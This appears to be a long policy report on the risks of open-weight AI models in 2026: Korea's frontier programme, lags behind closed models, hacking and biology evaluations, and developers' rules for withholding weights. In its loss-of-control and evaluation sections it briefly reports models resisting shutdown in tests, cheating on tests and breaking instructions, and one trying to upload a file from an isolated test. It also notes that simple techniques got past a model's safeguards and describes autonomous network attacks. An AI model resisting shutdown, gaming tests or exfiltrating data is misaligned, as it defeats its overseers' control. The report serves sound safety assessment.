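Korea could still write such a clause. It plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate programme for a frontier model from March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). In October the vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, said the ministry had not yet fixed the selection criteria and would invite bids after parliament voted on the budget in December. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) quotes Ryu describing the planned model as a national security asset. That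 view might make officials more willing to keep the model closed. The state would probably also have a say in the decision as a major shareholder.

### How far behind the leading open models they are

*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, ahead of Upstage's model at 37, SK Telecom's at 35 and LG's at 31. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a home computer, scored 52 in the same month, even though SK Telecom's model has about 25 times as many parameters. Anyone looking for a capable model to misuse would have little reason to choose SK Telecom's.

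Motif's model equalled the score of Qwen3.7-Max, which led the Chinese models when Alibaba launched it in the middle of the year. That would put Korea's best model only a few months behind China's best on this index. The true gap is probably larger, because the index tests only English text and Motif's purchase of related data leaves some doubt about how well the score reflects ordinary use. Artificial Analysis also revises its tests regularly, so scores from different months may not be fully comparable.

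Publishing any of these models now would probably add little to what attackers can already download. But a general index could miss an exception, such as a model with unusually good hacking skills for its size. Soket intends to sell to defence and cybersecurity customers, so it may have a commercial reason to develop those skills.

### What could close the gap

Korea's new programme would bring in far more money. Ryu told reporters that handing out 1,000 processors at a time would not produce a frontier model, and wants private investors to match the government's contribution. Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies but thinks Korea could come close to China's top open models. *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) reports a more ambitious official goal of overtaking the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. Achieving either goal would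 bring a Korean developer to a capability level where withholding weights could matter.

*Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports Bae's argument that industry doesn't always need a huge frontier model and often does better with one designed for its field. If so, Korea could publish specialised models and keep the frontier one for vetted users without giving up much of what it wants from openness.

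Building on a Chinese model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. The developer starts at the level of the best model it can download and adds its own languages or skills. Because the base is already public, the extra danger is limited to what the new training adds. But such a model does not make a country independent, and Korea's contest checks that each entry meets a minimum standard of originality. Distillation from a foreign model is harder to detect because the team ends up with its own weights, though it may have copied many of that model's abilities, including dangerous ones.

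Training is also getting cheaper for developers who can learn from others. Soket spent $10 million to $12 million on research and development, but only $2 million to $3 million of that went on the final training of Eka-1. The rest paid for other work, including earlier experiments. Developers such as the Apertus team publish their methods, which can spare the next team some of that expense. A programme with a fixed budget could then afford a larger model or a second attempt.

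A larger number of capable national developers would raise the chance that somebody publishes a dangerous model by mistake. In the earlier illustration of independent developers, adding two national developers to a group of five raises that chance from 41% to 52%. A developer that needs an open release to keep its public funding may also misjudge a model's danger more often than the others.

These programmes would matter more if Chinese developers began to withhold their best models. Foreign users would look for the next best open model, and a Korean or French one could attract a lot of attention. Governments that had feared losing access to Chinese models would also have a stronger reason to fund their own. Defenders would still have time to prepare before a national developer matched the withheld model, but Motif's score suggests that they might have only months.

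## How close downloadable models are to the dangerous lines

By most estimates, the best downloadable models are three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Defenders therefore have roughly that long after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before it appears in one that nobody can withdraw. But a lag in months doesn't show which capability lines open models have already crossed, and an average over many skills can obscure how capable they are at a dangerous one.

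### How far open models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. By May 2026 it had raised its estimate to four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tech Jack Solutions gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the later figure, so the small increase may be due to chance.

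The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that in September 2026 open models lagged by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

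These lags measure the time since a closed model first reached the same level, not the capability gap with today's best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. After closed models improve suddenly, an open model can be only a few months behind by this measure and still be much less capable than the best closed model.

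The estimates also leave out models that outsiders can't test. If a closed developer has a stronger model that it hasn't released, the true gap is larger.

### A small gap in one dangerous skill

Suppose an index averages ten skills, and an open model lags by five months in nine of them but has no lag in the tenth, hacking. Its average lag is 4.5 months, so anyone relying on that average would expect months of warning about a hacking ability that people can already download.

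The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a milder case of this. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only four months before GLM-5.2.

The gap also varies by hacking skill. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, outscored Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but did worse than Western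 models on other security and coding tests.

Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than finding one, and an open model that matches frontier models at finding flaws can still trail far behind at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which tests exploitation, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar split in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the strongest open model at hacking. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier.

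On long attacks against a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 trailed by almost seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks to test models on. Taken together, its tests indicate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

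| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 |

Epoch and CAISI disagree about whether the gap in hacking is larger or smaller than the general one. They used different tests, but timing may also matter. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a model from before those jumps. Epoch's gap of six to seven months, counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, also ends before April, so by that measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 either.

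### The Kimi K3 assessment

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and before it published the weights, the British and American institutes released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rests on two tests because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run.

The first was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing V8 to running code of its choice, which would let an attacker take over the target.

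In a study of cyberattack ability, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest alone. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

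The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, a finding Webster cites when discussing why Beijing has allowed such releases. But they concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways, since it had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

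The one success came in a sample of only ten attempts, but a model with that success rate would be useful to a patient criminal. If attempts were independent, 22 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one success. On a real network, early failures might alert the defenders, though a criminal could also try 22 different companies.

Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes switched off the American models' service-side safeguards to measure their full ability. Anyone using those models through the public services faces these safeguards, but a downloaded Kimi K3 has no service-side safeguards.

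### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that some of the model's multistage attacks succeeded in tests by the company Irregular.

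Anthropic argues that GLM-5.3 has given the public the kind of cyber ability that Anthropic first saw in Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The figures on safeguards matter mainly for the hosted version, because people who download the weights can remove the refusals.

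In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee) reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker can read a fix, work out what flaw it repairs, and exploit that flaw before the update reaches users. This is stronger evidence of danger than a benchmark score because the target was a browser that people use every day, although the model could use the published fixes to locate the flaws.

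Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was more capable. AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger security than those AISI had used before. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) rated it about level with Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that represented the closed frontier in June. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so it trailed the closed frontier by four to five months.

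In July, AISI warned that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched a closed model that came out after both. Downloadable models have become much more dangerous, even though the lag has stayed about the same.

### OpenAI's Astra models on a harder network

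Closed frontier models have advanced as well. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, with the security company SpecterOps. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's security design had passed a review and the builders had planted no route for the attacker. A model therefore had to find a way in that the builders didn't know about.

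Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before.

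| Model | Weights | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | The Last Ones | Step 11 of 32 on average |
| Kimi K3 | Open | The Last Ones | Step 17 on average, 1 of 10 attempts completed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

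AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards for these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the Astra models' success reflects a real advance.

Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, which AISI had described a week earlier as its hardest network. Open models have therefore caught up with the best closed models of June but remain clearly behind those of the autumn.

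### Biology

There is much less public evidence on biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test measured willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count the same as one that could help build a weapon.

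Open models appear to be only slightly behind closed ones in textbook science knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On a harder set of olympiad problems, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%, respectively. Neither test covers the practical laboratory troubleshooting that someone making a weapon would need.

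OpenAI used a better method in August 2025, when it trained gpt-oss on harmful tasks before testing it. For biology, it trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model to solve security puzzles in a programming environment. The altered versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the High threshold in both areas. In biology, the altered gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of existing open models.

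That result applies to a model that is now well behind the best open ones, but the method is still useful. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place and did not train the model for harm, and AISI did not try to get the most out of the models in its July comparison, so their results probably understate what a skilled attacker could achieve. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to run code and open files. People can keep improving that software long after a model's release.

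OpenAI's test may overstate what a small group could do, because its staff had more computing power and expertise than most attackers. But a state's weapons programme might have specialised data that OpenAI lacked.

### Loss of control

Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model dates from late November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews. The rates were 12% with service-side safeguards and 40% without them. The result is evidence of how the model tends to behave in a contained test. To escape human control, the model would also need the ability to copy itself to other machines, obtain computing power and avoid detection.

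GLM-5.3 also violated instructions in Irregular's tests. This could make an agent unreliable without making it uncontrollable. The hacking results may be more relevant here, since a model that can break into networks by itself has one of the skills it would need to spread.

### What defenders gain from open models

The best-known defensive use of an open model is Hugging Face's investigation of the OpenAI model that broke into its systems. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The case shows that safeguards can also block defenders, and that defenders can keep working by running a model on their own machines.

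By its own count, Z.ai found 2,436 flaws when it used GLM-5.3 to search 269 software projects. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity. The flaws included some in operating systems and browser engines, and some were about 40 years old.

Developers can provide much of this benefit without publishing weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to the closed Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But such programmes leave many people out. Foerster says that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than those who study defence. AISI also depends on open weights for some of its safety research.

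Low prices help both smaller organisations and attackers. On short tasks that both models solved reliably in AISI's July tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics within a week. The Firefox exploits support Papadatos's view, since the attacker only needed to act before users received the update. Mozilla could use the same model to find flaws earlier, but it would still have to deliver each fix to every user.

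Defenders may not need a model with every dangerous skill. Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models for finding flaws in code. A model that finds flaws but is poor at exploiting them would give defenders much of the benefit with less risk, although a skilled attacker could still exploit the flaws by hand.

### Which lines open models have crossed

| Capability line | Position of the best downloadable models in December 2026 |
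|---|---|
| Hacking, OpenAI's High level | Probably crossed |
| Hacking, OpenAI's Critical level | Near |
| Biological weapons, OpenAI's High level | Unknown, possibly crossed |
| Loss of control | Unknown, with no agreed line |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking capability. GLM-5.3 beat Sol at finding flaws and has produced working exploits for a major browser. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the best closed model of June. At least one of these two downloadable models probably meets the standard that OpenAI applied to Sol.

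The main reason to suspect that a downloadable model has crossed the line in biology is indirect. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a High rating in July 2025, and GLM-5.2 matches the general ability of a closed model released five months after that. If GLM-5.2's biological skills are equally advanced, a model at the High level has been available to download since June 2026. But general ability is an average, and GLM-5.2's biological skills could be well below it. A test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss could settle the question.

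OpenAI defines the Critical level for hacking as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits don't meet the first condition, because they started from published fixes. Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure on AISI's hardest network suggests that it doesn't yet meet the second.

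If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, a downloadable equivalent of Astra, which reached this level in September 2026, would arrive between January and April 2027. It could take longer if Astra's advance is unusually hard to reproduce. The estimate assumes that whoever builds the equivalent will publish it.

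## Which developers have rules for withholding weights

If an open-weight developer builds a model equivalent to Astra in early 2027, its own rules will be the first thing that could stop it from releasing the weights. Few of the main open-weight developers have published a rule that would do so. DeepSeek issued one in December 2026. Meta has a safety framework but has weakened its promise to pause, and Moonshot's stated aim covers only hacking.

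To stop a dangerous release, a developer has to set a capability threshold and commit to withholding the weights of any model that crosses it. It also has to test the model without its hosted service's safeguards, which downloaders won't have, and decide on open release separately from hosted release. DeepSeek's policy includes all four requirements. For example, ChinaTechNews reports that approval for the hosted service doesn't count as approval to release the weights.

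| Developer | What it has published | What would make it withhold weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Risk policy (December 2026) | Red lines and a comparison with rival models |
| Meta | Safety framework | Danger thresholds, with a weakened pledge to pause |
| xAI | Safety framework | Thresholds with no procedure linking them to release |
| Nvidia | Safety framework (2025) | Limits early access to a frontier model's weights to essential staff |
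| Moonshot | Stated aim (October 2026) | Extending the frontier of cyberattack ability |
| Tencent | Statement on responsible release (November 2026) | No condition stated |
| Alibaba | Principles and banned uses | No condition stated |
| Z.ai | General open-weight framework, written with Concordia AI | No framework of its own by June 2026 |
| Mistral | No full framework by June 2026 | No condition stated |

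The June dates come from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June.

### Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba

Meta's framework explains how the company identifies risks and what attackers might do with a model, and it includes provisions on loss of control. The institute's reviewers still asked Meta to make its thresholds measurable. Without measurable thresholds, two people at Meta could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had exceeded one.

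The reviewers also found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near their danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do. For a developer that publishes weights, such a condition would replace a fixed limit with one that varies with competitors' actions.

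Z.ai's position matters more than most because its GLM-5.3 has already produced working exploits for Firefox. The company helped Concordia AI write the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, but contributing to this general guidance doesn't commit Z.ai to following it. The Future of Life Institute considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, but the institute's reviewers thought Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek relied entirely on government guidance, and said this amounted to "complete passivity" about the gravest risks.

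Alibaba's *Model Governance* page lists six principles and bans uses such as fraud and bypassing security safeguards. Alibaba can respond to violations with warnings, account limits, suspension from Qwen services or legal action. Most of these measures don't work against someone running a downloaded Qwen model, who has no account to suspend. The page sets no capability threshold and has no rule for withholding weights.

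### What Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba changed in late 2026

In October and November, all three companies announced that they had removed hacking material from the training of their newest models.

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general programming skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered version still beat the previous Kimi model. AISI later rated it about level with Claude Mythos 5, so the filtering did not keep it below the best closed models of June.

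Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a loose standard because it is relative to the best existing models, and would restrain Moonshot only if it overtook every closed developer. Astra is already at or near the frontier, so Moonshot could publish a model as good at hacking as Astra without extending it, even though that model would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. The standard also doesn't distinguish between a closed model with monitoring and a free download, and it doesn't cover biology.

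Kimi K3 would have passed the same test. Moonshot published the model's weights after the British and American assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Tencent launched its flagship model, Hy4, on 4 November. The company had filtered out training material on writing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Tencent's specialists then tested Hy4 and found no sign that it raised the risk of hacking or could make harmful biological experiments substantially easier, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site relaying Reuters. The company promised to publish a report on these tests with the weights.

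Tencent (2026) said when it launched Hy4 that the weights would follow within days. It released them 16 days later, on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The delay gave the company a little time to see how people used the model before releasing the weights irreversibly, but it was far shorter than the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues found best for defenders in their modelling.

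This was more cautious than Tencent's approach in August, when it published the weights of an early version, *Hy4 Preview*. On the release page, Tencent wrote that it would "rather ship early and hear what breaks". That is a sensible way to find ordinary bugs, but not to find dangerous abilities.

Tencent's new safeguards focus on hacking and biology. In the same announcement, Tencent promoted Hy4's progress towards "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, and said the model had already optimised the training infrastructure for smaller models. A developer worried about loss of control would want to test that ability before publishing the model.

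Alibaba used safety training and data filtering for Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed. Stan connects these changes to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. In October the Canadian developer Cohere reported that the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

Filtering suits a developer that wants to keep publishing weights because it lowers the expected harm (H in the decision rule) and keeps most of the value of adoption (A), whereas withholding the weights gives up much of A. But an attacker could download the filtered model and train it on hacking material, much of which is public. This would be easier if the model already had strong general programming skills, so filtering may not lower H much for such a model.

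### Who signed the shared commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level, which would require them to withhold its weights.

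The signatories at Seoul included Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Z.ai. Nvidia and MiniMax joined later. Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the three developers still in South Korea's contest did not sign. Newer American developers such as Reflection and Thinking Machines were not among the Seoul signatories either.

Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai still had none of their own in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Signing is therefore a poor indicator of whether a company has a rule. DeepSeek now has a more specific rule than several companies that signed.

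Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 through China's AI Industry Alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about their safety practices. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not have to set a danger threshold or publish a framework, so a company could keep every promise and still release a model that was good at hacking. The lack of thresholds and published frameworks also makes it hard for outsiders to judge which companies have kept their promises.

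The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, has more demanding terms, but it is a template that any developer may use and has no signatories. It sets red lines that a model should not cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. DeepSeek drew on the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework for its December policy.

### How independent reviewers grade the developers

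The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas for its summer index, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, the experts considered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it assigns responsibility.

| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
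|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (for comparison) | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies that mostly sell closed models got the best grades in the index, and those that publish their strongest or nearly strongest models got the worst. The index left out Moonshot, Tencent, MiniMax and Nvidia, and it predates the measures of late 2026. DeepSeek fell from a D in December 2025 to an F in the summer grades, five months before its new policy came out.

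Critics often object that such grades reward published policies over practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The Future of Life Institute's own *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) partly attributes the gap between the leading companies and the rest to limited disclosure. DeepSeek's policy would probably improve its next grade, even if the company never used the policy to withhold a model.

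The objection is only partly right about this index. xAI published a framework but still finished below Z.ai and Alibaba overall, which had none. The reviewers marked xAI down because its tests had large gaps and they could find no meaningful safety team. Several indicators also measure models directly, including whether their safeguards survive fine-tuning, which matters a great deal for open weights.

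A company's failure to submit a transparency report is weak evidence of poor safety work. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked companies to report on their flagship models for its December 2025 transparency index. Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI did so, but researchers there had to write the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic, according to the centre's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic nevertheless came first in the safety index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency had declined across the industry in 2025.

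### Tests that companies keep private

In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for frontier risks, including the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not published the results. If the report is right, the company was doing some of the work of a safety framework more than a year before it published a policy. Its F for risk assessment may therefore understate how much it knew about its models.

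A developer has reasons to keep such tests private. A bad result could alarm regulators and customers, and once the weights are public, criminals could also use it to choose which model to download. Private tests can still be useful if managers delay or retrain a model because of them.

But an outsider who sees only the release can't tell whether the developer found no danger, found some and fixed it, or found some and published anyway. Other developers can't learn from the result either, so private testing prevents the information sharing that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Developers could share the most sensitive findings with one another or with a public testing institute without revealing the details to attackers.

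## How DeepSeek and MiniMax decide what to withhold

DeepSeek has set out when it would withhold a model's weights, but it has not yet announced that it is withholding any under those rules. MiniMax is holding back the weights of its new flagship, M4, until it finishes safety tests.

DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of its internal risk policy on its website on the evening of 3 December 2026. The next day, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Guancha, reported that the document had disappeared from the site. The article relied on copies that other people had saved and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may only be correcting the text, or it may be reconsidering the policy. Because DeepSeek could also rewrite the policy before a difficult decision, the document is better evidence of the company's thinking in early December than of what it will do with a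 future model.

### What DeepSeek tests for

DeepSeek reaffirms that it will keep publishing weights. It says open release speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect a model's behaviour and lets users keep control of their data. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that DeepSeek also thinks users can adapt open models to their own security needs, and that this makes society less dependent on any single closed system.

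DeepSeek's policy covers large-scale cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons at any stage from design to use, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to influence large numbers of people or those who make important decisions. Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* reports that loss of control includes a model copying itself, seeking power, resisting changes to its goals, and creating or improving AI systems by itself. The framework by Tse and colleagues leaves out loss of control.

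In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. Liu illustrates the difference between ability and tendency with deception, since a model may be able to deceive people without tending to. The distinction is more useful for a hosted service than for downloadable weights, because anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can change its tendencies. The model's ability should therefore count most when DeepSeek decides whether to publish weights.

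Zhidongxi lists DeepSeek's test without service-side safeguards as a condition only for the middle of three risk tiers. *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (Liu and TechNode, 2026) instead describes the test as applying to every open-weight candidate.

This test evaluates the model as released. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention a step like OpenAI's, which trained gpt-oss to do harmful tasks. Without that step, the model's trained refusals could make it look safer than the altered copies people would soon share.

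### The three tiers

DeepSeek assigns each candidate a tier in each risk area by comparing it with the best open and closed models.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
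| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, and committee approval |

A model's tier does not depend on its overall ranking, so a DeepSeek model that trailed its rivals in most subjects could still need the strictest review if it was unusually good at biology.

At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes protections that still work after release. One candidate is careful selection of training data, and the policy commits staff to checking the data's sources and filtering it before training. DeepSeek must also consider releasing an L2 model in stages. The early stages would have to offer something other than a download, such as hosted access.

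The red-line analysis tests whether the remaining risk is too close to a level that no release should reach. According to Guancha, DeepSeek uses five red lines across the four areas, all taken from a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each red line depends on where people use the model, who might cause the harm and what the model enables them to do. For open weights, DeepSeek would therefore have to assume the most dangerous plausible user.

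DeepSeek's new ethics committee must approve any L2 or L3 release of weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. They may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the staff who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release, according to ChinaTechNews.

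If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model as planned. According to the news portal 凤凰网, the alternatives are to pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Publishing a safer version would preserve much of the value of adoption. But if DeepSeek removed an ability through further training, someone who downloaded the model might be able to restore it with more training, so the company would need to test for that too.

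### Why the same model can move to a lower tier

DeepSeek's tiers move when its rivals release new models. Suppose, using numbers invented for this report, that hacking ability is scored from 0 to 100, the best open model scores 60, and the best closed model scores 80.

| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's candidate | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
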